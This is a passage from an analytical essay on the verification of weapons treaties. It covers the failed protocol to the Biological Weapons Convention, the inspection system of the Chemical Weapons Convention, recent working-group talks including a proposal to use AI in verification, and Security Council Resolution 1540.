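Under the convention, a member that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may hold a veto. Russia lodged the first such complaint in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The Council voted down its proposal for an investigation.

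The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments finished negotiating in 1968, included inspections. Both superpowers badly wanted to know whether West Germany or Japan was building a nuclear bomb, but they worried much less about any country's biological weapons. That difference and Soviet secrecy are enough to explain why the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors.

### The expert study and the draft protocol

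By 1991 the Cold War was ending, negotiators had nearly finished a chemical weapons treaty with inspections, and Iraq's weapons programmes had alarmed many governments. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was scientifically feasible. The experts met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures, from reading scientific journals to interviewing staff and taking samples. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could help.

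In September 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to draft a legally binding agreement. Under its mandate, the measures were to cover all relevant sites and be reliable, yet intrude as little as possible. The American delegate, Donald Mahley, told the conference that every measure in the new agreement should be mandatory and legally binding, and that governments should consider site visits as well as declarations (Dando and Whitby, 2024, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*). In July 1998 the United States joined 28 other countries in calling for declarations, visits, rapid investigations and a small permanent organisation to run them.

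The group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a compromise text in the spring of 2001. It would have required members to declare:

- their biodefence programmes and sites;
- laboratories with the highest level of containment, and some at the next level down;
- larger containment sites for plant diseases;
- certain kinds of work with listed pathogens and toxins;
- vaccine plants, and other production plants above a certain capacity.

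Small teams would then have visited randomly selected declared sites for up to two days, with two weeks' notice. The host would have decided how much they saw. If a declaration was unclear, other members could have asked for an explanation and eventually a visit. A member that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation of a particular site or a suspicious outbreak. A site investigation would have needed approval from a majority of the new organisation's executive council.

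Visits and investigations were meant to work together. A government that wants to cheat can use a declared site, where it may receive visitors, or a hidden one, where any discovery is incriminating because the site should have been declared. Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, defended this combination in 1998. Tucker also wanted the protocol to combine declarations with inspections, and to reward countries that complied and punish those that did not.

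### Whether inspectors could detect cheating

On 25 July 2001 Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the traditional approach was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". He said the draft would not help detect cheating and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

The evidence on whether inspections can detect a weapons programme is mixed. Several governments held trial inspections during the 1990s. The Netherlands and Canada tested one at a large vaccine plant for the expert study, and Britain and Brazil later held a practice visit. Participants generally reported that visitors could tell whether a site matched its declaration. But the hosts had nothing to hide, so the trials showed much more about how disruptive a visit would be than about whether it would expose a weapons programme.

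After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq had powers that no government would accept in a voluntary treaty, but they still needed four years to expose its biological weapons programme. Iraqi officials claimed that a plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. The inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the food for bacterial cultures, and could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. This was a form of material accountancy, applied to growth medium because nobody could count the bacteria themselves. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents for weapons. The inspectors did not learn that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads until after a senior official defected that August.

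Inspections can expose a large programme if the inspectors are persistent and have wide powers. The draft protocol would have given its inspectors much weaker powers. The British and American teams that toured Soviet and Russian institutes had come away with strong suspicions but no conclusive proof. A small, well-hidden programme would probably have escaped the protocol's inspectors.

The protocol's best-known defenders belonged to a University of Bradford project that included Dando and Whitby. Its leader, Graham Pearson, had run Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment for ten years. Mahley had said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give useful, accurate or complete information. In August 2001 the project published a 48-page reply, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol: A Huge Mistake Based on Illogical Assessments*. The paper argued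 that no inspection under any treaty gives complete information, and that visits had often settled a suspicion or strengthened it. It added that without the protocol, governments would have to rely on press reports and intelligence estimates, which tend to reflect the worst case.

The draft protocol's defenders also denied that it was a verification protocol in the narrow sense. They said it was meant to give members more information about one another and so, over time, more confidence. This conceded a lot, because the Americans wanted to know whether the protocol would catch violators. American officials held to that stricter standard for years. In 2018 they said, in remarks published by UNODA (2021), that a binding system must give reasonable confidence that other countries are keeping their core commitments.

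When nuclear safeguards missed Iraq's enrichment programme, governments responded by giving the IAEA more powers. The US government treated the likelihood that biological inspections would miss violations as a reason to have no inspectors at all. Biological programmes are easier to hide, but that does not explain why flawed inspections were worth improving for nuclear weapons but not worth starting for biological ones.

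### Biodefence and trade secrets

American officials had good reason to worry about exposing biodefence work. In September 2001, six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times revealed several secret projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to learn how easily someone else could do it, though it used only harmless microbes. The government called the projects defensive, but some arms control specialists thought the bomblet broke the treaty. Foreign visitors could easily have taken either project for part of a weapons programme.

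Inspectors would have wanted to see biodefence work first, because earlier weapons programmes had often been disguised as biodefence. Excluding it from inspection would have protected any Russian weapons programme as well as American secrets. As a compromise, the draft required countries to declare their biodefence work but gave them considerable control over what visitors saw.

The American drug industry led the opposition based on trade secrets. Its trade association, PhRMA, accepted investigations of sites under strong suspicion but opposed routine or random visits to plants that nobody suspected. A production strain or fermentation process can be very valuable, and a trained visitor might learn about it from the equipment layout or a sample. Companies also feared that news of a weapons inspection could hurt their reputations even if inspectors found nothing. The Russian visits to Pfizer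 in 1994 had strengthened these fears.

Drug plants already admit government inspectors who check the safety of medicines, but those inspectors mostly work for governments that the company can sue. The trial visits are better evidence, and they suggest that the risk to trade secrets was real but manageable. Staff covered sensitive equipment or withheld documents, and visitors could usually still do their job. The Bradford project also found that the draft would have put a lighter burden on ordinary industry than the chemical treaty, under which international inspectors were already visiting private companies.

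It was harder to satisfy all three American objections at once. Every limit on what visitors could see helped protect companies and biodefence laboratories, but also made the draft less likely to catch a violator. American negotiators had asked for some of these limits, and Washington then rejected the draft partly because it was too weak. Vaynman and Volpe describe this dilemma in their account of the "dead zone", and the history of the protocol is probably the best evidence for their theory.

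The theory does not explain why governments with similar secrets reached different decisions. European drug companies also disliked random visits, and Britain had a large drug industry and a serious biodefence programme, but the European Union's members, including Britain, were ready to accept the draft. American companies had more to lose, but their government was also less interested in overruling them.

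### Mahley's later account

In 2010 Mahley published a personal assessment of the negotiations, which Dando and Whitby quote at length. He still thought the chemical treaty was a bad model, and called it an albatross around the negotiators' necks. But he also wrote that a protocol was "never a priority objective for senior political leadership" in Washington. Cabinet members and their deputies rarely discussed it, and nobody told the agencies to put serious effort into alternatives.

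According to Mahley, American agencies studied the proposals that other countries made in Geneva, many of them adapted from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and concluded that the proposals would not work, but did not ask what would. This conclusion made the United States a sharp critic of the draft.

Dando and Whitby conclude that the US government never seriously studied the alternatives and that its officials did not all think the task impossible. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the matter. Mahley, who had delivered the rejection, had reason to blame his superiors' inattention, and Dando and Whitby had spent years supporting the protocol. But Mahley's account is more persuasive than most excuses because it counts against the official position he had presented in 2001. If he is right, the technical difficulties were real, but the country with the most expertise never tried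 to find out how far it could overcome them.

Other governments share the blame. In 1997 more than 120 of them signed a ban on landmines without the United States. They could have adopted the protocol the same way but decided not to. Dando and Whitby note that some countries that had seemed to stall during the talks became keen advocates of verification once the talks ended. By then they could support inspections with little risk of having to accept any.

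The American position outlasted the administration that adopted it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (2009) reported that the Obama administration's biological strategy also avoided the protocol. A policy that survives several changes of party usually rests on more than one president's dislike of treaties. The biodefence establishment and the drug industry both favoured leaving things as they were, doubts about detection strengthened the case for doing so, and no group with comparable influence pushed for change.

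### Declarations and a staff of four

Without the protocol, the main source of official information is the annual declarations that members agreed on in 1986 and extended in 1991. Governments are supposed to report their high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual disease outbreaks and past weapons work. About 100 of the nearly 190 members now file in a typical year, whereas fewer than half did until about 2020.

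INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* says the declarations "vary in quality and participation". Nobody checks them, and many governments keep theirs from the public. The Soviet Union filed declarations in the late 1980s while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. A false declaration can still be useful because it gives other governments a specific claim to compare with their intelligence, but they have no agreed way to follow up on what they find.

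The convention had no permanent staff until 2006, when members created an Implementation Support Unit of three people. They added a fourth post in 2022. The unit collects the declarations, organises meetings and advises governments that ask, but it has no authority to question what a government reports.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and weapons sites, is much larger, and the IAEA is larger still. The figures below are rounded and describe the mid-2020s.

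| | Biological convention | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | 4 | About 500 | About 2,500 |
| **Yearly budget** | About $2 million, including meetings | About €80 million | More than €400 million, over a third of it for safeguards |
| **Routine inspections** | None | Chemical industry and declared weapons sites | Civilian nuclear material and sites |

The IAEA's total budget exaggerates the contrast, because the agency also promotes nuclear medicine, power and safety. But its safeguards alone cost more each year than the biological convention would spend in half a century at the current rate. The convention's tiny budget is mostly a consequence of its weakness, though people often cite it as a cause. Inspectors are expensive, and the convention's support unit doesn't need them because members have not given it anything to inspect. The lack of staff does weaken the convention in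 one way, because there are no experienced inspectors to improve the methods or argue for a larger role, as the IAEA's staff could after Iraq.

### The working group of 2022

American policy began to soften in 2021. In *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach*, Sullivan (2021) called for new ways to strengthen compliance and urged delegations to abandon "all-or-nothing mindsets". At the convention's review conference a year later, an American official said members should explore possible verification measures. The conference set up a working group with 60 days of meetings over four years.

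The group has seven topics: international cooperation and assistance, developments in science and technology, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for countries that suffer an attack, and the convention's organisation and finances. It must also recommend how to set up two new bodies, one to give scientific advice and one to promote cooperation. All its decisions require consensus.

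This rule gives every member a veto, so any one of them can hold up a paragraph that all the others accept. The convention has no board like the IAEA's, which can decide by majority vote and so was able to refer Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. In December 2025 the group failed to finish its report as planned. The annual meeting that followed lasted one day instead of three because Russia blocked the agenda, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026).

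### The American proposal to use AI

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was surprising because the United States had ended the last verification talks. Russia called the idea "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

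Little followed from the passage, which took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The Trench found no official paper explaining it. In December American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), included the question "What exactly is AI?" The main speaker, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, suggested AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned effective verification measures at the end of his speech but did not connect them with AI.

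The experts Fluegel describes disagree about how useful AI would be for verification, but none expects it to be enough on its own. Software could compare a country's declarations with its publications, its purchases and satellite imagery far faster than any human team, which would be valuable to an office of four. But the convention bans work according to its purpose, so the same microbial culture may be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. Someone would still have to visit the laboratory and question its staff, and the country under suspicion would have to trust whoever ran the software.

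Fluegel advised treating the speech as a political opening, whatever its technical merits, and using it quickly. In early December 2025 he was already warning that the opportunity was slipping away. At the working group's February 2026 session, American delegates wanted any verification talks to focus on the convention's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy them. Many others wanted a wider scope, some of them to include the convention's promise of technical cooperation. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) also describes a dispute over whether every verification measure must be legally binding or voluntary ones could also be useful.

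### Transfers and the session of December 2026

The members agree that the 2027 review conference should create another working group, open to all of them, to discuss compliance and verification. Even if it does, the result will be more talks, and inspections will remain a distant possibility.

Work on the rest of the report moved quickly in 2026. By the official count, delegates had provisionally agreed about 75% of the text by the end of February and 93.5% by the end of the August session. But nothing binds anyone until the whole report is adopted, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records several delegations reopening paragraphs in August that they had accepted in informal talks. Most delegations broadly supported the draft, but Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and in August the United States objected to passages on outside donors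 and on regional and gender balance among scientific experts.

The hardest dispute was over transfers of biological materials and equipment. The convention forbids members to help anyone obtain biological weapons, but also promises them the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries cite the ban when they refuse to license a sale, and insist that the decision is theirs alone. Some importing countries see refusals as a form of economic sanction and want a way to challenge them, based on the promise of exchange. India and Norway led talks on the issue in August. Delegates agreed on a paragraph about transfer restrictions by repeating what earlier review conferences had said, but left part of it open. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also singled out transfers as deeply contested.

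Poorer countries expect something in return for accepting more scrutiny, as they did when they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear suppliers could offer reactors and fuel under inspection and keep enrichment and reprocessing largely to themselves. Biology is harder to divide this way, because the equipment a country wants for making vaccines may also be what worries the exporter. The dispute over transfers therefore has a technical cause as well as a political one, though better inspections might ease it by giving exporters more confidence in their customers.

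The working group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the remaining issues. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in a video message, urged delegates to reach consensus that week and warned that AI and other advances were making biology's destructive power more accessible.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had told delegates in August that without an agreement the whole process risked "imploding". Some delegates were already wondering privately whether to move the work to another forum, and CBW Events suggested the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as the obvious candidate. If the report does reach the 2027 review conference, members will still have to approve it and pay for the new bodies. The chairman has warned that if that conference only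 starts the process, some decisions may have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

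## Inspection of diffuse materials under the Chemical Weapons Convention

International inspectors were already visiting American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention when the United States decided in 2001 that foreign inspectors should not visit its vaccine plants. The convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in April 1997, and 193 states now belong to it. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

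The Chemical Weapons Convention is the hardest case for the argument that cooperation depends on controlling inputs. Private companies make chemicals in huge quantities worldwide, and some ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make pesticides, plastics and medicines. If governments could agree on inspections only when materials are scarce and mostly state-owned, we would expect the convention to have no inspectors, just as the Biological Weapons Convention has none.

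### Schedules, thresholds and routine visits

The convention bans all toxic chemicals intended as weapons, including those not yet invented. To make inspection manageable, it also sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) sets the criteria by how dangerous a chemical is and how useful it is in peacetime. Sarin and mustard gas are on Schedule 1. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, is on Schedule 3. A fourth group covers plants that make other organic chemicals and might be able to switch to making weapons.

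Companies that handle more than a certain weight of a covered chemical in a year report to their own government, which sends a declaration to the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate. The OPCW can also inspect larger sites. The site and inspection figures below come from its annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

| | Peaceful use | Declaration required above | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
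|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | Little or none | 100 g a year | 28 | 11 |
| **Schedule 2** | Some, in modest quantities | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 229 | 42 |
| **Schedule 3** | Large-scale industry | 30 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| **Other organic chemicals** | Large-scale industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types | 4,441 | 137 |

The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic and 200 in 2024. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would visit a Schedule 2 site every five or six years and a plant in the largest group about once every 32 years. Britain wants the OPCW to return to 241 inspections a year, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). By August 2025, inspectors had made 4,891 industry visits in more than 80 countries.

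Inspectors give five days' notice before visiting a plant in one of the two largest-volume groups, and they stay for at most 24 hours. They compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They took samples on only six of the 200 visits in 2024. They recorded no doubts about compliance that year, but they asked for fuller declarations after 108 visits, and three plants turned out not to be inspectable because of errors in their declarations.

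For 2023, member states declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold, and 567 of those entries contained discrepancies. They traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals that year, too much to track the way the IAEA tracks plutonium. The chemical system therefore relies much less on material accountancy than the nuclear one does, and inspectors mostly check whether a plant is doing what its owner says it is.

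### Managed access and the unused challenge inspection

Companies and armies protect their secrets during inspections through managed access. A host may cover equipment, lock away papers or limit which rooms the inspectors enter, but must then try to show them in some other way that nothing illegal is going on. British officials developed the idea in practice inspections at their own military sites in the late 1980s. The United States had proposed in 1984 that inspectors should be able to go almost anywhere at short notice, apparently expecting the Soviet Union to refuse. When the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, the United States became less keen, and managed access offered a way to limit inspections without abandoning the proposal.

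Routine inspections cover only declared sites. To check for hidden ones, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. An investigation of a site under the draft biological protocol would instead have needed a majority in favour.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although governments regularly accuse one another of breaking the treaty. An accuser risks being wrong in public, may have to reveal intelligence, and can expect a demand for inspection in return. Managed access also gives a guilty host some room to hide evidence. Each year without a request probably makes the first one look more hostile. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain accused Russia but invited the OPCW to take samples in England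 instead of demanding an inspection of a Russian laboratory.

American law would complicate such a visit too. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. The United States thus accepted chemical inspections but limited them, for much the same reasons that it rejected biological inspections in 2001.

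### Declared stockpiles and Syria

The treaty's largest achievement is the destruction of existing weapons. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Fourteen states declared 97 former weapons plants, then demolished 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. OPCW inspectors made more than 3,500 visits to check this work.

Those totals cover only what governments declared. Syria joined in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus, and gave up more than 1,300 tonnes. It then amended its declaration 20 times as inspectors found gaps, and OPCW investigators concluded that its forces went on using chemical weapons. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) lists 19 unresolved questions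 about the old programme and more than 100 places that may have belonged to it. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but were told that somebody had removed them a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs under OPCW supervision, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The following month, Koblentz warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

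Inspectors in Syria had the right to ask questions for eleven years, but most of the answers they received came only after a revolution. A determined government can seriously limit what a chemical inspectorate can do. The chemical convention still offers more than the biological one, because the OPCW kept a list of discrepancies, published its doubts and had trained people ready when the government changed.

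### Tonnes and kilograms

The chemical system was possible partly because chemical warfare needs a great deal of material. Tucker's *Verification Provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, written soon after the treaty took effect, put a militarily significant quantity at 80 to 1,000 tonnes of a chemical agent, but only kilograms to tens of kilograms of a biological one. Making hundreds of tonnes of a chemical agent takes a fairly large plant and a proportional amount of ingredients. A threshold of 30 or 200 tonnes therefore makes military sense.

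Tucker concluded that weight limits would not work for biological agents because cultures multiply. He also thought that a biological production plant could fit in a small building, and that outsiders would be unlikely to find it without a defector or a spy. Chemical inspectors also have the advantage that nerve agents leave lasting traces and don't occur in nature, so a positive sample is hard to explain away. Anthrax can occur naturally in soil, so a positive sample may not have come from a weapons program.

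Input control therefore explains part of the chemical treaty's success, though the control is looser than in the nuclear case. Governments can't count the world's chemicals, but they can look for production on a military scale, as the input-control explanation predicted for a diffuse material.

The chemical stockpiles also gave governments a reason to want inspectors. Russia and the United States owned more than nine-tenths of the declared weapons, and neither would have destroyed its own without being able to check that the other was doing the same. When talks on the biological protocol began, no government had an acknowledged biological arsenal to give up in exchange.

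Expectations had also changed. Zanders (2001), in *Challenges to Disarmament Regimes*, points to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which both superpowers and their allies accepted inspectors on their territory. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s had made the danger vivid. But if governments had based controls only on how many people a weapon could kill, biological weapons would have had inspectors before chemical weapons did.

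Governments created the OPCW's inspectorate from nothing in 1997, which also counts against the idea that biology lacked inspections because it lacked an established agency. Once the inspectorate existed, governments found it easier to expand, as the institutional explanation predicts. In 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24, over Russian objections, to let the organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. But in March 2026 the director-general said that his staff had no authority to investigate alleged attacks in Sudan on their own initiative.

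### The chemical industry's part in the treaty

Diplomats started consulting chemical companies long before the treaty text was final. In 1989 industry representatives from around the world met government officials in Canberra and publicly supported a ban. Companies opened plants for trial inspections, and their trade associations commented in detail on thresholds, notice periods and the handling of confidential papers. Vaynman and Volpe note that the industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets. It won, among other limits, a cap of 20 inspections a year for any one country's plants in the two largest-volume groups.

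The companies had reputational and financial reasons to help. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment for its chemical weapons from Western firms, and the industry did not want people to associate it with poison gas. The treaty also forbids members to trade Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, and the main American trade association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join. The association lobbied hard for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

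American drug companies never faced a comparable penalty for staying outside a biological protocol, and they opposed routine visits. The chemical industry's support for one treaty and the drug industry's opposition to the other fit the political explanation. But the chemical industry's cooperation also had a technical cause, because its secrets were worth far less than the drug companies'. Tucker observed that most chemical products are not very secret and that chemical companies worried mainly about manufacturing processes they had not patented or could not patent.

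Treating that cause as decisive would be wrong, though. The trial inspections of vaccine plants suggested that managed access could protect most biological secrets as well, and European governments were prepared to rely on it. The trade penalty, which turned exporters into supporters of the chemical treaty, was also a choice made by its negotiators.

### Equal ratings in different zones

Vaynman and Volpe's table of technologies gives chemical technology and modern biology (since 1953) identical ratings: military uses that are hard to tell from civilian ones, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet it places biology in the "dead zone", where agreements should fail, and chemical technology in the zone where states can tolerate intrusive inspections. With these placements, the outcomes appear to support the theory in both cases, strongly for chemistry and moderately for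 biology.

The article's stated reason is that chemical weapons had a niche role in the armed forces. Biological weapons did too, and a few pages earlier the article describes both as confined to specialised units with narrow missions. It later calls chemical technology's mix of low military and high commercial integration "unique", although its own table gives the same mix to biology and airships. Of these three technologies, it counts only the chemical one as having low integration overall, and it lists airships among the highly integrated technologies.

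If one rule applied to all of them, the theory would clearly miss one of the 29 episodes. If military integration decided the matter, biology would join chemistry in the zone where inspections are tolerable, and the failure of the biological protocol would count against the theory. If high civilian integration were enough to put a technology in the dead zone, chemistry would join biology there, and the OPCW's 4,891 industry inspections would count against the theory. One miss would do little to discredit a theory that does well elsewhere, but these two cases matter most for explaining why biology has no inspectors.

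Vaynman and Volpe define integration by how widely a technology is used and how cheap it is, and by that measure the chemical industry is at least as integrated as biotechnology. A defender of the ratings could reply that "high" covers a wide range and that biotechnology's secrets are more valuable than those of bulk chemicals. Tucker's comparison supports this. But the value of a typical plant's secrets and the quantity of material a violator needs are both separate from integration, and they help explain the two outcomes better than the ratings do.

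The quantity of material probably mattered most for whether inspections could work, and politics for whether governments wanted them. Inspectors looking for tonnes have a reasonable chance of noticing something even if equipment is covered and the visit lasts one day, but inspectors looking for kilograms need much more access, which makes the argument over secrets harder to settle. Limited biological inspections might still have been useful, and the Iraqi case suggests they could have caught a large programme. But supporters of the biological protocol had to promote less effective inspections to an industry with more to protect, without a stockpile or a trade penalty to help them.

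Toxins, which are poisons from living things, show how much the choice of treaty can matter. Both conventions ban them as weapons. Ricin and saxitoxin are on Schedule 1 of the chemical convention, so laboratories that make more than the permitted trace amounts must declare them to the OPCW, while the biological convention has no inspectors to check the same work. In February 2026 five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with a toxin first found in a frog. Russia denies responsibility. The OPCW's director-general replied that the chemical convention covers the use of any toxic chemical to kill, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. Governments extended chemical rules to biological poisons without much trouble, but routine visits to 28 declared Schedule 1 sites are unlikely to find a secret laboratory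 that makes a single dose.

### Terrorists below the thresholds

The treaty's inspections are also poorly suited to finding terrorists, who need smaller quantities than an army, so that job falls to the police. Aum Shinrikyo made its nerve gas in Japan before the treaty took effect, but routine inspections would probably not have stopped it, because the sect would not have declared its plant. A challenge inspection would have required another government to suspect the site and accuse Japan.

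Inspections also do little where no government is in control. OPCW investigators concluded that the Islamic State fired mustard gas shells at the Syrian town of Marea in September 2015, almost two years after Syria joined the convention. A field hospital treated 55 casualties, at least 11 of whom had symptoms of exposure to the gas.

The treaty does more against terrorists through criminal law. Every member must make it a crime for anyone on its territory to develop, acquire or use chemical weapons. OPCW (2026) reports that 131 of the 193 members have laws covering all the basic requirements, 36 have laws covering some of them, and 26 have reported no law or not reported at all. Hardly any government objects to banning terrorists from making nerve gas, so the gaps that remain after almost three decades suggest neglect more than disagreement.

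Governments and companies are mostly responsible for keeping chemical weapons ingredients from people who would misuse them. The OPCW runs courses on chemical security, and in 2025 experts agreed on draft guidelines to help smaller firms check who their customers are. OPCW inspectors, like the IAEA's, verify what a site makes but have no mandate to enforce physical security standards. A separate US federal programme required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists, but Congress let it expire in July 2023. The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons under international supervision that same month.

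Destroying those weapons meant that terrorists could no longer steal them. This is probably the treaty's most useful contribution against terrorism, and it worked best for the stockpiles that governments had declared and guarded. The OPCW still describes the diversion of Syria's leftover weapons and materials to non-state actors as "an acute risk".

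## One duty for three kinds of weapon in Security Council Resolution 1540

Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons each have their own treaty, and the treaties differ so much that it is hard to tell how much of the gap in cooperation comes from the rules and how much from the materials. Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted on 28 April 2004, covers all three in one text. It obliges every government to keep these weapons, and the materials for making them, from non-state actors, and a single committee tracks their compliance. If governments have still done less about pathogens than about plutonium, the wording of the duty and the fear behind it cannot explain the difference.

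### What governments must do

The resolution forbids governments to support any non-state actor that tries to obtain such weapons. Governments must also make it a crime for non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use them, or to help or pay someone who does. The most demanding part covers "related materials", which governments must account for and secure in production, use, storage and transport. They must also physically protect these materials, police their borders, and control exports and goods in transit.

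The resolution requires "appropriate effective" measures and leaves each government to decide what is appropriate. Governments can find much more detailed guidance for nuclear material than for pathogens.

| Duty under the resolution | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal law** | Physical protection convention and nuclear terrorism convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
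| **Accounting** | IAEA safeguards | Declarations to the OPCW | No international system |
| **Physical protection** | Amended physical protection convention and IAEA guidance | No treaty standard | Voluntary guidance from the World Health Organization |
| **Export control** | Lists agreed by nuclear suppliers | Treaty limits on trade, and the Australia Group's list | The Australia Group's list |

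The duty is worded the same way for all three kinds of weapon, but the term "related materials" is less clear in biology. It means items that could help someone make a weapon and that already appear in a treaty, in a suppliers' arrangement or on a national control list. The chemical convention lists chemicals in its schedules, but the biological convention has no list of organisms, and most governments do not belong to the Australia Group, the relevant suppliers' arrangement. A government with no list of its own may therefore have promised to account for dangerous pathogens without deciding which ones it means.

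### The Security Council as a legislator

President Bush asked the Council for a resolution of this kind in September 2003. A few months later the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling enrichment technology abroad. According to Knopf, the attacks of September 2001 and the discovery of Khan's network prompted the resolution. The network had exposed a gap in the treaties, which bind governments but contain little about private dealers. A Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for Libya, and Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on such exports until 2010, six years after the resolution required one.

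The Council adopted the resolution unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all members. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) explained that this was much quicker than negotiating a treaty. A treaty would also have bound only the countries that joined it, and might have waited as long for ratifications as the physical protection amendment later did.

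Several governments disliked the Council making law by resolution. The Council normally responds to a particular crisis, but here its fifteen members were writing permanent law for all 191 UN member states. India, which was not on the Council at the time, warned against it taking on legislative powers. Pakistan, then a Council member, objected that five nuclear-armed states with vetoes were a poor choice to oversee non-proliferation. Algeria said the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate but accepted the resolution as an exceptional response to an urgent danger. Pakistan and Algeria both voted for it.

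The objectors won some limits. The resolution does not alter any country's rights under the three treaties or authorise force. The committee can ask for reports and put countries in touch with donors, but it cannot inspect a site or punish a government. Chyba called the resolution an "extraordinary experiment in Security Council lawmaking" and worried that governments would come to see it as a hollow set of aspirations.

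The complaint about legitimacy was also practical, since parliaments may be slow to enact a rule they had no part in writing. Knopf found that many initiatives of this kind burden developing countries and can sharpen their resentment of the countries that already have the technology. He recommended more assistance and presenting the work as part of everyone's security. Still, hardly any government has refused outright to take part. By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent the committee at least a first report.

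### The committee's figures

The committee keeps a table, called a matrix, for each country. Each matrix has a few hundred boxes that record whether the country has a particular legal measure for a particular kind of weapon, and whether it has penalties or other means of enforcing that measure. A small group of experts fills in the boxes, mainly from the government's reports, its published laws and what it has told bodies such as the IAEA. The government can comment before the committee approves the matrix.

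The committee reviews all the matrices together every few years. Daniel Feakes, who then headed the Biological Weapons Convention's small support unit, drew attention to the figures prepared for the 2022 review. Feakes (2022), in *Open Consultations on the Comprehensive Review of Resolution 1540 (2004)*, quoted them from a background paper:

| | Possible measures that the committee had recorded worldwide |
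|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | 61% |
| **Chemical** | 58% |
| **Biological** | 50% |

These are percentages of boxes, so 50% could mean that half the world's governments had every biological measure and the rest had none, or that every government had half the measures.

The biological rate here is about four-fifths of the nuclear one, a much smaller gap than in inspections. Resolution 1540 does not require anyone to let foreigners into a laboratory, so the small gap fits Vaynman and Volpe's argument about the drawbacks of inspections.

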